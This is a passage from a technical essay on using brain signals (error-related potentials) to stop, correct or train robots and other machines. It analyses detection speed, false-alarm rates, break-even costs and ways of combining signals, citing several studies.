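Benjamin Blankertz, one of the researchers in the braking study, told Scientific American that the group could not tell from the brain signal when a driver had finally decided to brake. A driver might see a hazard, prepare to brake and then swerve instead. An assistance system could wait for clearer evidence to avoid braking against the driver's wishes, but waiting would use up some of the 130 ms.

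Haufe, Kim and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in a real car on a closed test track (*Electrophysiology-based detection of emergency braking intention in real-world driving*). The brain signals and the time gained were similar to those in the simulator, and remained so when drivers did a listening task meant to resemble a passenger talking. This is evidence that movement and electrical noise in a car need not eliminate the advantage. But a test track has far fewer distractions than ordinary traffic, where drivers also see many hazards that do not require emergency braking.

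### What the time is worth in distance

A robot arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 1 millimetre each millisecond, and a car at 100 km/h travels nearly 28. The table converts the measured times into distance, assuming constant speed until the machine begins to slow down. It leaves out signal transmission time and braking distance.

| Time | Robot arm at 1 m/s | Car at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
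| EEG gain in the glider, about 35–75 ms | 3.5–7.5 cm | 1.0–2.1 m |
| EEG and muscle gain in the braking simulator, 130 ms | 13 cm | 3.6 m |
| Stick movement in the glider, 414–427 ms | 41–43 cm | 11.5–11.9 m |
| Brake press in the simulator, 660 ms | 66 cm | 18.3 m |
| Button press with the arm brace, 746 ms | 75 cm | 20.7 m |
| Decision by Baxter's decoder, 810–830 ms | 81–83 cm | 22.5–23.1 m |

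An arm moving at this speed would travel more than 80 cm before a decoder like Baxter's reached a decision, and many reaching movements would be over by then. With a decoder as fast as those in the glider study, the arm would still travel 35–39 cm, a few centimetres less than with a button press. That difference could matter if someone's fingers were just ahead of the gripper, but not in most other cases.

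The machine then has to slow down. At a constant deceleration a, an object moving at speed v travels a further v²/2a before it stops. An arm that slows at 5 metres per second squared would travel another 10 cm, and a car at 100 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared would travel another 48 metres. The 3.6 metres saved in the braking experiment are therefore only about 5% of the car's total stopping distance.

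Those few metres can still prevent a collision. A car that is 3.6 metres short of the distance it needs to stop would hit the obstacle at about 27 km/h, but with the earlier braking it would just stop in time. If the glider study's gain of 35–75 ms carried over to a car, it would prevent collisions at up to 14–21 km/h. A small time saving is therefore worth having if it is real and the system does not often brake for no reason.

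### The missing live comparison

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published live experiment comparing how quickly the same people's ErrPs and button presses stop the same machine. Existing live tests of ErrP detection give only partial information about speed.

In their two studies, Lopes-Dias and colleagues used a motion sensor to track the hand that steered the robot arm, and in the later one they note that people instinctively stopped moving when they noticed an error. They could therefore have compared when the hand stopped with when the decoder detected an ErrP, but they do not report this comparison. The hand may often have stopped first, because the decoder had learned from EEG up to 750 ms after the error, and in the later study they accepted any detection within 1.5 seconds.

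*Advancing passive BCIs* (Pan, Zander and Klug, 2024) describes a more recent live test, from an August 2023 competition that used the same powered arm brace as Kim and Kirchner's experiment. Pan and colleagues trained a decoder on one volunteer's recordings. More than three months after those recordings, they ran it in Berlin, without new calibration, while the volunteer wore the brace in Bremen. They won with a false alarm rate of 1.7%.

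The decoder examined 900 ms of EEG at a time, including 800 ms from after the supposed error. The brace's original eight users had responded by hand after about 750 ms on average. This doesn't prove that the decoder was slower, because a sliding window can trigger a detection before it contains the whole response. But the competition scored teams on how closely they estimated the time of the error and how long their computers took, not on whether they were faster than the hand, and it accepted computing times of up to three seconds.

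In half of the live test, the volunteer squeezed a ball after noticing an error, as in the original recordings. The organisers could therefore have compared each squeeze with the decoder's output for the same error, but they would have had only ten errors from one person.

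## How often would it stop a machine wrongly or miss a real error?

Even if an ErrP could stop a machine sooner than a hand could, most of the stops might be unnecessary. A working machine makes errors far less often than the machines in the experiments did, so a larger share of detections would be false alarms, even if the detector performed as well as it did in the laboratory.

### Rare errors

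In the live test by Lopes-Dias and colleagues, the detector caught 70% of the errors and passed 86.8% of the correct movements, so it raised a false alarm in 13.2% of them. A supervisor needs to know the reverse: if the detector has just halted the machine, how likely is it that the machine had made an error? Bayes' rule gives the answer. If p is the base rate,

share of stops that are justified = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)]

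The numerator is the share of all actions that are errors and lead to a stop. The denominator adds the share that are correct but also lead to a stop. In the experiment, 30% of the trials contained an error, so the numerator is 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.21 and the denominator is 0.21 + 0.7 × 0.132 = 0.302. About 69% of the stops would be justified. The table repeats the calculation for more reliable machines.

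| Actions that are errors | Justified stops | False stops per justified stop | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | 0.4 | 82% | 70% |
| 10% | 37% | 1.7 | 85% | 90% |
| 1% | 5% | 19 | 87% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 188 | 87% | 99.9% |

As errors become rarer, the detector's accuracy rises, because accuracy then depends almost entirely on the correct actions, and the detector lets most of those through. But an alarm also becomes very weak evidence that the machine made an error.

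A test with equal numbers of errors and correct actions is even further from real use. McGuire and Moshfeghi's decoder for pilots' errors was right 87.8% of the time in an in-flight test of this kind. Suppose it caught 87.8% of errors and let through 87.8% of correct actions. Then 88% of its alarms would be justified in the test, but only 0.7% would be if one action in a thousand were an error.

Chavarriaga and colleagues describe one of the few experiments in which errors were naturally rare. Nine people typed numbers that a computer dictated, and they hit the wrong key in 0.42% to 3.58% of keystrokes. Decoders trained on each person's own EEG caught 69% of the errors but also flagged 48% of the correct keystrokes. At those rates, only 0.6% to 5% of alarms would mark real errors. The errors were the typists' own, so this is not direct evidence about machines. But the researchers suggest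 that the decoders did badly partly because they had so few errors to learn from, and a reliable machine would cause the same problem.

### False stops per minute

The correct movements in Lopes-Dias and colleagues' experiment lasted 2.02 seconds on average. A false alarm in 13.2% of them amounts to about one every 15 seconds of motion. In an hour of continuous motion, the arm would make about 1,780 movements and halt wrongly about 235 times.

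If one movement in a thousand were an error, the same hour would contain about two errors. The detector would miss 30% of them, or roughly one every two hours. If a supervisor needed ten seconds to check and restart the arm after each false stop, the stops would add 39 minutes to every hour of motion. To limit false stops to one an hour at this pace, the detector would have to let 99.94% of correct movements continue.

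These figures apply to a machine that moves continuously. With a time-locked detector, the number of false stops depends on the number of actions, not the hours worked. At the same 13.2% rate, a machine that acted once every ten minutes would halt wrongly about once every 76 minutes. That might be acceptable if its actions are hard to undo.

### Moving the threshold

A higher threshold would reduce the false stops but miss more errors. The ROC curve, from which the AUC is calculated, shows this trade-off by plotting the TPR on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that the detector never halts anything. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs steeply at first, because the highest scores come mostly from errors. It then flattens, because each further drop halts many more correct actions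 but few more errors. It ends in the top right corner, where the detector halts everything. A detector that guesses would follow the diagonal between the two corners.

Lopes-Dias and colleagues' detector operates at one point on such a curve, with a false positive rate of 13.2% and a true positive rate of 70%. They chose the threshold that gave the highest product of the true positive and true negative rates, which ignores how often errors occur. Wimmer and colleagues used the same rule for the personal decoders in the glider study, and note that a designer could change it where false detections do more harm than missed errors. With a reliable machine, the designer would want a much stricter threshold, which would cause fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

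The figures below estimate how many errors the detector would then miss. They assume that the scores for errors and for correct movements follow two bell curves of equal width, set far enough apart to give the measured rates. Real scores may not follow this pattern, so the estimates are rough. The last column also assumes one error in a thousand movements.

| False alarm rate | Errors caught | False stops per hour of motion | Justified stops |
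|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2% | 70% | 235 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 89 | 1% |
| 1% | 25% | 18 | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 7% | 2 | 7% |

At the strictest setting, the detector misses 93% of the errors, and most of its stops are still false. The University of Tartu system caught 53% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 2%. This sketch would give 34% at that rate, so the Tartu system did better if the false alarm rates are comparable.

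Lowering the threshold does not always catch more errors, at least in asynchronous detection. Lopes-Dias and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the detector had raised no alarm earlier in the trial. With the threshold at zero, the detector would raise an alarm at the start of every trial, so by this count it would catch no errors. In practice, that alarm would stop the machine before it could make an error.

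### When is an alarm worth obeying?

A veto can be worth having even if most of its stops are false, provided that the errors it prevents are bad enough. Let H be the harm done by an error that continues, and S the cost of stopping a correct action. After an alarm, there is some probability q that the machine has made an error. Continuing then costs q × H on average, and halting costs (1 − q) × S. The machine should halt if

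q × H > (1 − q) × S

The value of q comes from Bayes' rule, which is simpler here in terms of odds:

q / (1 − q) = [p / (1 − p)] × [TPR / (1 − TNR)]

The last term is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often the detector raises an alarm after an error than after a correct action, and for Lopes-Dias and colleagues' detector it is 0.70 / 0.132, or 5.3. Putting the two lines together gives the break-even rule:

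H / S > (1 − p) / (p × likelihood ratio)

With one error in a thousand actions, the right-hand side is 999 / 5.3, or about 190. Obeying the alarm therefore makes sense only if a missed error is at least about 190 times as bad as a false stop. This matches the number of false stops per justified stop in the first table, because preventing one error means putting up with that many false stops. With one error in a hundred actions, the ratio falls to 19. In the experiment itself it was 0.44, so obeying the alarm would have been worthwhile even if a false stop had been twice as bad as an error.

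A ratio of 190 is possible. If a false stop halts production for ten seconds, the veto breaks even when an error would halt it for about half an hour, and a broken tool or a crushed hand would be far worse. But S probably grows with the number of false stops, because several a minute may lead people to ignore the system or switch it off, and it would then prevent no errors.

H must include only the harm that the stop prevents. If half the damage is done before the machine halts, the ratio doubles to about 380.

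Better detectors lower the break-even ratio. In the glider study, the personal decoders caught 85.1% of the errors in which a ring jumped aside and raised no alarm in 94.1% of the correct trials. Those rates give a likelihood ratio of 14 and a break-even ratio of about 70. When the glider turned while the volunteer was steering, the rates were 65.5% and 85.2%, which give a break-even ratio of about 225. For the same error, the decoder that used only other people's recordings had rates of 52.0% and 59.4%, so stopping the machine on its alarm would be worthwhile only if an error did about 780 times as much harm as a false stop.

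These calculations treat all alarms alike, but some scores are much higher than others, and a system could apply the rule to each score separately. It would first have to correct the scores for the base rate of errors in the training data. Suppose a classifier was trained on recordings with 30% errors. If its uncorrected output is a 90% probability of an error, and the machine errs once in a thousand actions, the true probability is about 2%.

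### Would the laboratory rates hold?

All of this assumes that a detector would have the same TPR and TNR on a reliable machine as in the laboratory, but there are reasons to expect either higher or lower rates.

Very frequent errors produced smaller responses, so rarer errors may produce larger ones. Researchers generally think errors must be infrequent to produce a clear ErrP, so *On Error-Related Potentials During Sensorimotor-Based Brain-Computer Interface*, a study of another brain-controlled speller, fixed its error rate at 20%. No one knows how much larger the response would be at an error rate of 0.1%.

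A larger response would help mainly by allowing a higher threshold, which would reduce false stops without missing so many errors. Catching more errors without lowering the false alarm rate would help little, because the false stops come from correct actions. If the detector caught every error but its false alarm rate stayed at 13.2%, the share of justified stops would rise only from 0.5% to 0.75% when one action in a thousand is an error.

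Long, uneventful monitoring may instead weaken the response, as boredom and other work seem to do. The false alarm rate could also rise. Lopes-Dias and colleagues let their volunteers rest for as long as they liked before each trial. A supervisor who gets tired, talks and looks around would produce more varied EEG during correct actions, and some of it might resemble an ErrP.

A test on a reliable machine would answer this question, but it would take a long time. If the machine made one error in every thousand two-second movements, a volunteer would have to watch about 17 hours of motion to see 30 errors. The false alarm rate is much easier to measure, because a single hour would provide well over a thousand correct movements. Researchers could therefore find out fairly quickly whether a detector's false alarm rate is low enough for use, even if they could not measure its sensitivity to rare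 errors as precisely.

### A person with a button

People who press a button also miss errors and raise false alarms, so the fair comparison for a brain-signal veto is with their actual performance. In Kim and Kirchner's experiment with the powered arm brace, the volunteers missed 9 of 480 errors, which means they caught 98%. They also pressed wrongly five times in roughly 1,900 correct movements, a false alarm rate of about 0.3%.

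This gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 380, compared with 5.3 for the live ErrP detector. With one error in a thousand actions, about 27% of the presses would be justified, and a stop would be worthwhile if an error were just three times as harmful as a false stop. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on only five false presses. The errors were also abrupt and frequent, and the volunteers could feel them. But the gap is so large that the button would probably still clearly outperform the detector even if people did several times worse on a reliable machine.

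The glider volunteers and the online workers in the maze experiment missed a much larger share of the errors. Wimmer and colleagues looked for reactions only after errors, so the hand has no measured false alarm rate to compare with the decoders'.

A supervisor who overlooks an error will not press the button and will probably not produce an ErrP either, so both methods are likely to miss it. The detector also misses some of the ErrPs that do occur. If a supervisor notices 90% of a machine's errors and the detector finds 80% of the resulting ErrPs, the veto catches 72% of the errors.

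A person who is surprised by a machine can take another moment to see that nothing is wrong and leave the button alone, whereas the detector responds to the surprise itself. This may be one reason people with a button raise so few false alarms, though the extra moment is also partly why they are slower.

### When correction pays in brain-controlled spellers

Researchers have studied the benefits and drawbacks of ErrP vetoes most thoroughly in spellers, which let people type without moving. In the usual design, letters flash on a screen and the one the user wants evokes a P300. The computer shows its best guess and deletes it if an ErrP follows. Spellers make frequent mistakes, so they should be among the easiest machines for a veto to improve.

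Dal Seno, Matteucci and Mainardi (2010), in *The Utility Metric*, proposed judging such a system by its utility, the average benefit it gives the user per unit of time. Unlike accuracy, utility takes account of what the user has to do after a mistake. Ma, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BCI-Utility Metric for Asynchronous P300 Brain-Computer Interface Systems*, set out the calculation for a speller with no ErrP detector. Each selection takes c seconds and is right with probability a. After a wrong letter, the user has to select a backspace and then try the letter again, and either selection may go wrong in turn. The expected time T to get a letter right is therefore

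T = c + (1 − a) × 2T, which gives T = c / (2a − 1)

At 75% accuracy, each letter takes twice as long as a single selection. At 50% or below, the user never finishes, because corrections create new mistakes at least as fast as they remove old ones.

The same reasoning extends to a speller with an ErrP detector. If the detector takes no extra time,

T = c / [(2a − 1) + (1 − a) × TPR − a × (1 − TNR)]

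The second term in the brackets is the share of selections that are errors the detector deletes, each saving the user a backspace. The third term is the share that are correct but deleted anyway, which the user must repeat. The detector helps only if it deletes more wrong letters than right ones, which is the break-even rule when a missed error and a false stop are equally bad. A detector with a TPR of 70% and a TNR of 86.8% would speed up a speller that was less than 84% accurate and slow down a more accurate one.

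A small live test fits this calculation closely. In *Online Detection of P300 and Error Potentials in a BCI Speller* (2010), Dal Seno and colleagues had two people spell words of their own choosing with a speller that got 68% of letters right. The detector did better than chance for both people but didn't noticeably help either. For the first person, it deleted 23 of the 35 wrong letters and 23 of the 74 right ones. The gains and losses should cancel out, and utility was 1.0011 times what it would have been without the detector. For the second, it deleted 38 wrong letters and 46 right ones, and utility fell to 0.8733 times what it would have been (the formula above gives 0.89).

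Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder had more success in *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* (2012). Eleven people used a speller that chose a group of letters and then a letter within the group, and a detected ErrP after either choice made the computer repeat it. The researchers set the threshold to keep false alarms to at most 5%, but the rate came close to 10% for two people.

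They tested two detectors, one trained on a short calibration game in which people chose letters by pressing a key, and the other trained on the live speller. The first had an AUC of 0.79 and did not significantly change spelling speed. The second had an AUC of 0.90 and raised speed by 49% on average. That figure appears to be the mean of each person's percentage gain, which gives a lot of weight to people who started slow. The group's mean speed rose from 1.7 to 2.2 characters a minute, a gain of about a third.

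The benefit depended on how often the speller went wrong. When it made the right choice only 65% of the time, the better detector more than doubled the spelling speed. Above 95% accuracy, false alarms outweighed the errors caught, and people spelled faster with no detector. For the weaker detector, that threshold was 90%. One person's speller was right about 99% of the time, and their detector had an AUC of 0.99, the highest in the group. They spelled 2.7 characters a minute with or without the detector, because there was almost nothing to correct.

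Schmidt and colleagues partly chose the speller's error rate. More flashes per letter make a speller slower but more accurate, and they set the number to keep accuracy close to 70%. Without a detector, the speller might have been faster at some other setting, in which case the measured gain from adding one is too large.

However, correction does not always help less when errors are rarer. In *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Online Error Correction during P300-Based Spelling*, Perrin, Maby and colleagues (2012) tested a speller that replaced a rejected letter with the computer's second guess. Across 16 volunteers, the replacement did not change accuracy overall. But the people with the highest TNRs gained 4%, and Chavarriaga and colleagues report that the gains were larger for people who already spelled accurately. For these people, a low false alarm rate may have mattered more than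 having few errors to correct. Some volunteers preferred the speller without correction, even though their ErrPs were easy to detect, because they did not feel that correction helped.

In spellers, too, a brain signal may not be the best way to find errors. *Moving Away From Error-Related Potentials to Achieve Spelling Correction in P300 Spellers* (Mainsah, Morton and colleagues, 2015) reports that live ErrP detectors in spellers typically have a true positive rate (TPR) of 40–60% and a true negative rate (TNR) of 80–90%, which gives likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. The researchers used recordings from 19 people to simulate several ways of correcting their spelling.

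Replacing letters after a detected ErrP left accuracy unchanged at best and cut it by 47% at worst. Looking up the misspelled word in a dictionary, without using ErrPs, improved accuracy by 35–185%, and adding the ErrP detector's output changed that only to 35–190%. The simulation put the ErrP method at a disadvantage, because the speller had very little EEG from which to choose each letter and its second guess was often wrong too. A perfect ErrP detector combined with the dictionary would have improved accuracy by 43–433%, so knowing which letters were wrong was valuable. But the dictionary did almost as well (44–416%) when it used the speller's own estimates of how likely each letter was, which the speller had calculated before the user saw the mistake.

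## How can an unreliable signal be made more useful?

When machine errors are rare, a single ErrP alarm is weak evidence of one. At a base rate of 1%, only about 5% of the stops triggered by Lopes-Dias and colleagues' detector would be justified. Extra evidence can come from the same event, other observers, a clearer recording or many repetitions of the same action. Most of this evidence takes time to collect, which limits its use for a veto that must be fast.

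### Slowing down before stopping

A machine can respond to the first error signal by slowing down instead of stopping, then wait for more evidence before it either stops or speeds up again. The robots in the Oklahoma State project are meant to work this way.

A robot arm that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop in 10 cm. Suppose an alarm instead slows it to a quarter of its speed for 0.8 seconds, about as long as Baxter's decoder takes to record another stretch of EEG. If a second check then confirms the error, the arm stops about 26 cm after the first alarm, which is 16 cm further than if it had stopped at once. If it had kept moving at full speed until the second check, it would have travelled 90 cm before stopping.

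Each false alarm also loses much less time, about 0.6 seconds of motion compared with ten seconds if a supervisor has to check and restart the arm. At 235 false alarms an hour, the loss falls from 39 minutes to less than two and a half. If slowing down prevented as much harm as stopping, and one action in a thousand was an error, the veto would break even when an error was about 11 times as bad as a ten-second halt, instead of 190 times.

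A trustworthy second check is hard to find. More EEG from the same person may not provide one, because the person also sees the arm slow down. If the first alarm was false, the slowdown could provoke a secondary ErrP that looks like confirmation. A designer would have to train the decoder on both wanted and unwanted slowdowns.

A button press is better confirmation, but people would often press before a slow decoder had finished. The people wearing Kim and Kirchner's arm brace pressed after 746 ms on average, before Baxter's decoder would have reached its decision. A decoder as fast as those in the glider study, at about 375 ms, could slow the arm before the press, so the arm would stop roughly 30 cm sooner than with the button alone. The person would still decide whether to stop it, and a false alarm would only cause a brief slowdown. This looks like a sensible use for a fast but unreliable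 detector, although the glider decoders ran only on recordings.

### Faces, eyes and muscles

A person who notices a robot's mistake may also frown, laugh, lean forward or reach for the machine. Sensors can pick up these reactions, as the muscle electrodes did in the braking experiments and in the drilling task with Baxter.

If two signals go wrong independently, their likelihood ratios multiply. The ErrP detector's ratio is 5.3. A second detector that caught 85% of errors and raised a false alarm in 15% of correct actions would have a ratio of 5.7, and their combined ratio would be 30. If 1% of actions were errors, the share of stops that were justified would rise from 5% to 23%. However, the machine would stop only when both detectors raised an alarm, which would happen for only 60% of errors.

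In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) built a facial detector that reached about this accuracy under favourable conditions. Volunteers wore a neckband with two infrared cameras pointing up at the chin and cheeks. One neural network reconstructed the wearer's expression and head position from the images, and another predicted whether the wearer was reacting to a failure. The data came from 25 people who watched 30 short videos. A robot failed in a third of the videos, a person failed in another third, and nothing went wrong in the rest.

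The detector was right 65.8% of the time for people it had not been trained on, not much better than the 58% it would have scored by calling every moment neutral. Training on 5% of a person's own data raised the accuracy for that person to 84.7%. This figure is probably too optimistic, because the researchers picked the 5% at random from the same session, so the training and test data could contain neighbouring moments of a single reaction. A robot falling over during a football match is also more likely to change someone's expression than an arm reaching for the wrong part.

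Reactions outside the laboratory can be much slower. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and filmed the 49 people who used it. The robot made 43 errors, some of them planned, and people visibly reacted to 98% of them. But the reactions began an average of 18.8 seconds after the error first became recognisable. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably raised the average. Even so, a stop triggered by a visible reaction would often come long after the robot had finished the wrong movement.

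Many of the reactions were also ambiguous. People smiled after 60% of the errors, but they also smiled at other times in 62% of the interactions. Grimaces followed 21% of the errors and were more informative because they never appeared at other times. Shocked expressions followed 23% of the errors and appeared at other times in only 3% of the interactions. A detector could rely heavily on these two expressions, but most errors produced neither.

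Facial reactions, like ErrPs, can follow a correct action that surprises the watcher. Stiber and colleagues designed their robot to grip the cup tightly, but some customers took this for a mistake. Others reacted when the robot succeeded at a step it had failed before. The face and the EEG could therefore raise a false alarm together, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate the combined evidence. A grimace also produces muscle voltages that may reach the EEG electrodes, so both measurements could be picking up the same facial movement.

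More simply, the computer could use an eye tracker to ignore alarms that came when the person was looking away from the machine at the time of the supposed error. This would add almost no delay, because the gaze data would arrive before the computer had finished recording the EEG. It could remove false alarms caused by a conversation or a phone, which distracted people in 38% of the coffee robot's interactions, but it would not remove those caused by correct movements that surprised the person.

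### Safety rules and risky moments

Software can also check what the robot is about to do. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (Kim and Parker Jones, 2025) tested a monitor that sits between a brain-signal decoder and a robot. The study used existing EEG from nine people who had imagined moving their left hand, right hand, feet or tongue, and treated each imagined movement as a robot command. Unlike ErrPs, these imagined movements were deliberate, but the monitor's checks could apply to other brain signals.

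The monitor blocks a command if the decoder doesn't distinguish clearly enough between the four options, if the EEG contains too much of the fast activity that muscles often produce, or if the decoded command keeps changing. It also checks that the object is within reach, the arm is in a safe position, and the action is possible from the robot's current state. If any check fails, the robot stays idle. The checks take less than a millisecond in total.

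Kim and Parker Jones report that the monitor correctly blocked a wrong command or allowed a right one in 94–97% of trials. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the decoders were right in only 27–46% of trials, so a monitor that blocked everything would have scored 54–73%. The real monitor blocked 52–71% of trials, which would have left the user's robot idle more than half the time. A separate noise test gave a score of only 36.5% for clean signals, which is hard to reconcile with the main result.

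For an ErrP veto, the rules about the robot are the more valuable part. They don't depend on a person noticing anything, so they can act before an error is visible. A rule can keep a robot arm away from a person even if the supervisor isn't watching.

Rules that prevent a machine's errors would make the remaining ErrP alarms less trustworthy. If a machine errs in 1% of its actions and the rules prevent nine in ten of those errors, only 0.5% of the ErrP detector's stops are justified, down from 5%. The remaining errors may also be harder to see, because engineers tend to write rules for the obvious ones.

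The same software could help by identifying when an ErrP alarm should be given more weight. Suppose 90% of a machine's errors happen in 10% of its movements, such as those close to a fragile object. If the overall error rate is 1%, the rate within these movements is 9%. Compared with a detector that could stop the machine at any time, one that could stop it only during these movements would cause about 90% fewer false stops and catch 63% of all errors instead of 70%. Of its stops, 34% would be justified. This adds no delay, but the engineers have to know in advance where errors are likely.

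### Several watchers

Suppose two people watch the same machine, each with an electrode cap and detector, and the machine stops only if both detectors raise an alarm. If the detectors' mistakes are independent, both catch an error with probability 0.70 × 0.70 = 49%, and both raise a false alarm with probability 0.132 × 0.132 = 1.7%. The table extends this to three people, again using the rates of Lopes-Dias and colleagues' detector. The last column assumes 1% of actions are errors.

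| The machine stops if | Errors caught | False alarm rate | False stops per hour of motion | Justified stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One watcher's detector raises an alarm | 70% | 13.2% | 235 | 5% |
| At least two of three do | 78% | 4.8% | 85 | 14% |
| Both of two do | 49% | 1.7% | 31 | 22% |
| All three of three do | 34% | 0.2% | 4 | 60% |

Requiring every watcher to agree makes an alarm much more credible but misses most errors. Requiring two out of three to agree catches more errors than a single watcher does and causes about a third as many false stops.

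A stricter threshold for one watcher would also reduce false stops, but it would miss more errors than requiring several watchers to agree. If the detector's scores follow bell curves, as assumed before, one watcher with a false alarm rate of 1.7% would catch about 32% of the errors, compared with 49% for two watchers who must agree. At a false alarm rate of 0.2%, one watcher would catch 12%, compared with 34% for three.

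Adding the detectors' scores would work even better, because a very strong response from one person could make up for a weak one from another. On the same assumptions, this method would catch about 58% of errors with two watchers and 50% with three, at the false alarm rates in the table's last two rows.

Requiring detectors to agree adds almost no delay when detection is time-locked, because they all examine the same stretch of time. With asynchronous detection, the machine has to wait for the slowest detector whose agreement is needed. If detection times vary with a standard deviation of 150 ms, waiting for both of two watchers adds about 85 ms on average, and waiting for all of three adds nearly 130 ms.

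However, the mistakes of several watchers are unlikely to be fully independent. A slammed door, or a correct movement that surprises one person, may well surprise the others too. Suppose such shared surprises trigger every detector in 3% of correct actions, and the rest of each detector's false alarms are independent. Two watchers would then raise a false alarm together in 4.1% of correct actions instead of 1.7%, and only 11% of their stops would be justified. Requiring a third watcher to agree would lower this to 10%, because the third person can't filter out the shared surprises but does miss some real errors.

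Watchers also tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are obvious, with a TPR of 95%, and half are subtle, with a TPR of 45%. The average is still 70%, and two watchers who must agree would catch 55% of all errors, more than the 49% expected if their misses were independent. But they would catch only 20% of the subtle ones. Extra watchers don't help if part of the machine blocks everyone's view.

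People in a group also influence each other. When several people stood at the coffee robot, one person's reaction often set off reactions in the rest, and members also reacted to things unrelated to the robot. Stiber and colleagues suggest giving more weight to reactions that several members share. That is reasonable only if the members react independently, because laughter that spreads through a group is one observation, however many people join in. This matters less for an ErrP, which arises within about half a second of the error, before most people can respond to their neighbours. Putting people in separate rooms would remove the influence entirely, but the machine could still surprise them all at once.

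The figures above are calculated, and only EEG recorded from several people watching the same machine at the same time can show how often their false alarms coincide. Employing three supervisors to watch one machine would be hard to justify unless its errors were very damaging. The approach might make more sense in a control room, where several people already look at the same display.

### Clearer recordings

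The skull weakens and blurs the brain's electrical activity before it reaches the scalp. Surgeons can avoid this by placing electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography) or inside the tissue. Blinks and jaw muscles also interfere much less with these recordings.

Researchers have found error-related signals with both kinds of electrode and have used signals from implants to correct or adapt brain-computer interfaces, according to *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015). The paper also describes work in rodents that adapted an interface using activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in processing reward.

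An implant could shorten the delay if the signal were clear enough for the decoder to detect an error from the first peak. The person would still need time to see and recognise the error, and the brain would still respond to surprising but correct actions. People are unlikely to have brain surgery just to supervise a factory robot, so the obvious candidates are people with paralysis who already have an implant to control a robotic arm or a computer. The same electrodes might pick up their response when the device makes an error.

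### Training people to notice small errors

Another way to improve the signal is to train the watcher. Small errors produce weak ErrPs or none, partly because people do not notice them. Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2026), in *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, tried to train 32 volunteers over five days to notice such errors. They steered a cursor towards a target with a small joystick, and in half the trials the computer rotated the cursor's direction by 3°, 6°, 9° or 12° partway through.

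Half the volunteers had ordinary training. After each trial they said whether they had noticed a rotation, and the computer showed whether they were right. The other half received feedback on their brain activity. The computer showed them whether its decoder had found an ErrP and whether there had been a rotation, with a green circle if the two matched and a cross if they did not. Their task was to find a mental strategy that would make the two match more often.

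The researchers chose this method because the Pe, the later positive wave, is linked to awareness of an error. In the group with ordinary training, the Pe after a 6° rotation averaged 1.46 microvolts when people noticed the rotation and 0.43 when they missed it. The decoder used EEG from 200 to 800 ms after the rotation, but most of the useful information came from the Pe, so the feedback mainly reflected that wave.

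The table gives the share of small rotations that people noticed at the start of the first and fifth days.

| Rotation | Training | Day 1 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | Ordinary | 50% | 37% |
| 3° | Brain feedback | 31% | 53% |
| 6° | Ordinary | 69% | 77% |
| 6° | Brain feedback | 72% | 90% |

At 6°, the group with brain feedback did significantly better on the fifth day. At 3°, it improved significantly faster but had started well behind, and its lead on the fifth day was just short of statistical significance. Each person's daily score for a given angle came from only eight trials, so some of the change at 3° may be due to chance. The percentages also cover only trials with a rotation, so someone who became more willing to answer "yes" would score higher.

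The brain feedback may not have caused the improvement. The two groups saw different displays at different times, and nobody received false brain feedback for comparison. The Pe grew over the five days in the group with brain feedback, but at 6° it grew about as much with ordinary training, and its size did not differ reliably between the groups on the last day. Liu and colleagues acknowledge these problems and suggest a sham condition for future work.

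This kind of training adds nothing to the delay after each error, but it takes about nine hours per person. In a veto system, it could raise the share of small errors that produce a detectable response. It would do little about false stops. People who learn to see a 3° bend in a cursor's path also may not get better at spotting a badly placed drill. It is also unknown whether the improvement lasts for weeks or months.

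### Learning from many noisy judgements

Repetition is the most effective remedy for an unreliable signal. A veto can't use it because the decision concerns one action already under way, but a robot that learns from ErrPs can use repeated signals to reduce future mistakes. Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022), in *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, found that fewer studies had tried this than had tried to correct the current mistake.

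Suppose a robot can respond to a situation with action A, which is right, or action B, which is wrong. It gets a reward of 1 if the detector finds no ErrP and 0 if it finds one. With Lopes-Dias and colleagues' rates, A earns 0.868 on average, because the detector passes 86.8% of correct actions. B earns 0.30, because the detector misses 30% of errors. The gap is

0.868 − 0.30 = TPR + TNR − 1 = 0.568

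Trying each action once is not a reliable guide to which is better. If the robot picks the action that earned more reward, and chooses at random when they tie, it picks B 22% of the time after one try of each, 7% after three and 2% after five.

A robot can learn from even a very poor detector, as long as TPR + TNR is greater than 1. The drilling detector's rates were both about 54%, so their sum exceeds 1 by about 0.08. The robot would need to try each action about 210 times to pick the right one with 95% probability. That is slow, but if the same detector were used as a veto, its accuracy would stay at about 54% however long it ran.

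The gap does not depend on the base rate, which is the main reason learning tolerates mistakes that would ruin a veto. A learning robot compares the average rewards of different actions, and the right action keeps its higher average no matter how rarely the robot errs. A false alarm slightly lowers the estimated value of a good action, but later rewards correct the estimate.

Learning also removes the need for speed. The computer can wait until the movement is over, record EEG for longer and use filters that need later data. The feedback only has to arrive before the robot next makes the same choice.

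Averaging removes only random mistakes, though. If a watcher is surprised every time the robot takes a wide but safe path around a cable, the robot will learn to avoid the safe path. If nobody notices that the robot is damaging a part, the robot will keep being rewarded for doing so.

### Robots that have learned from ErrPs

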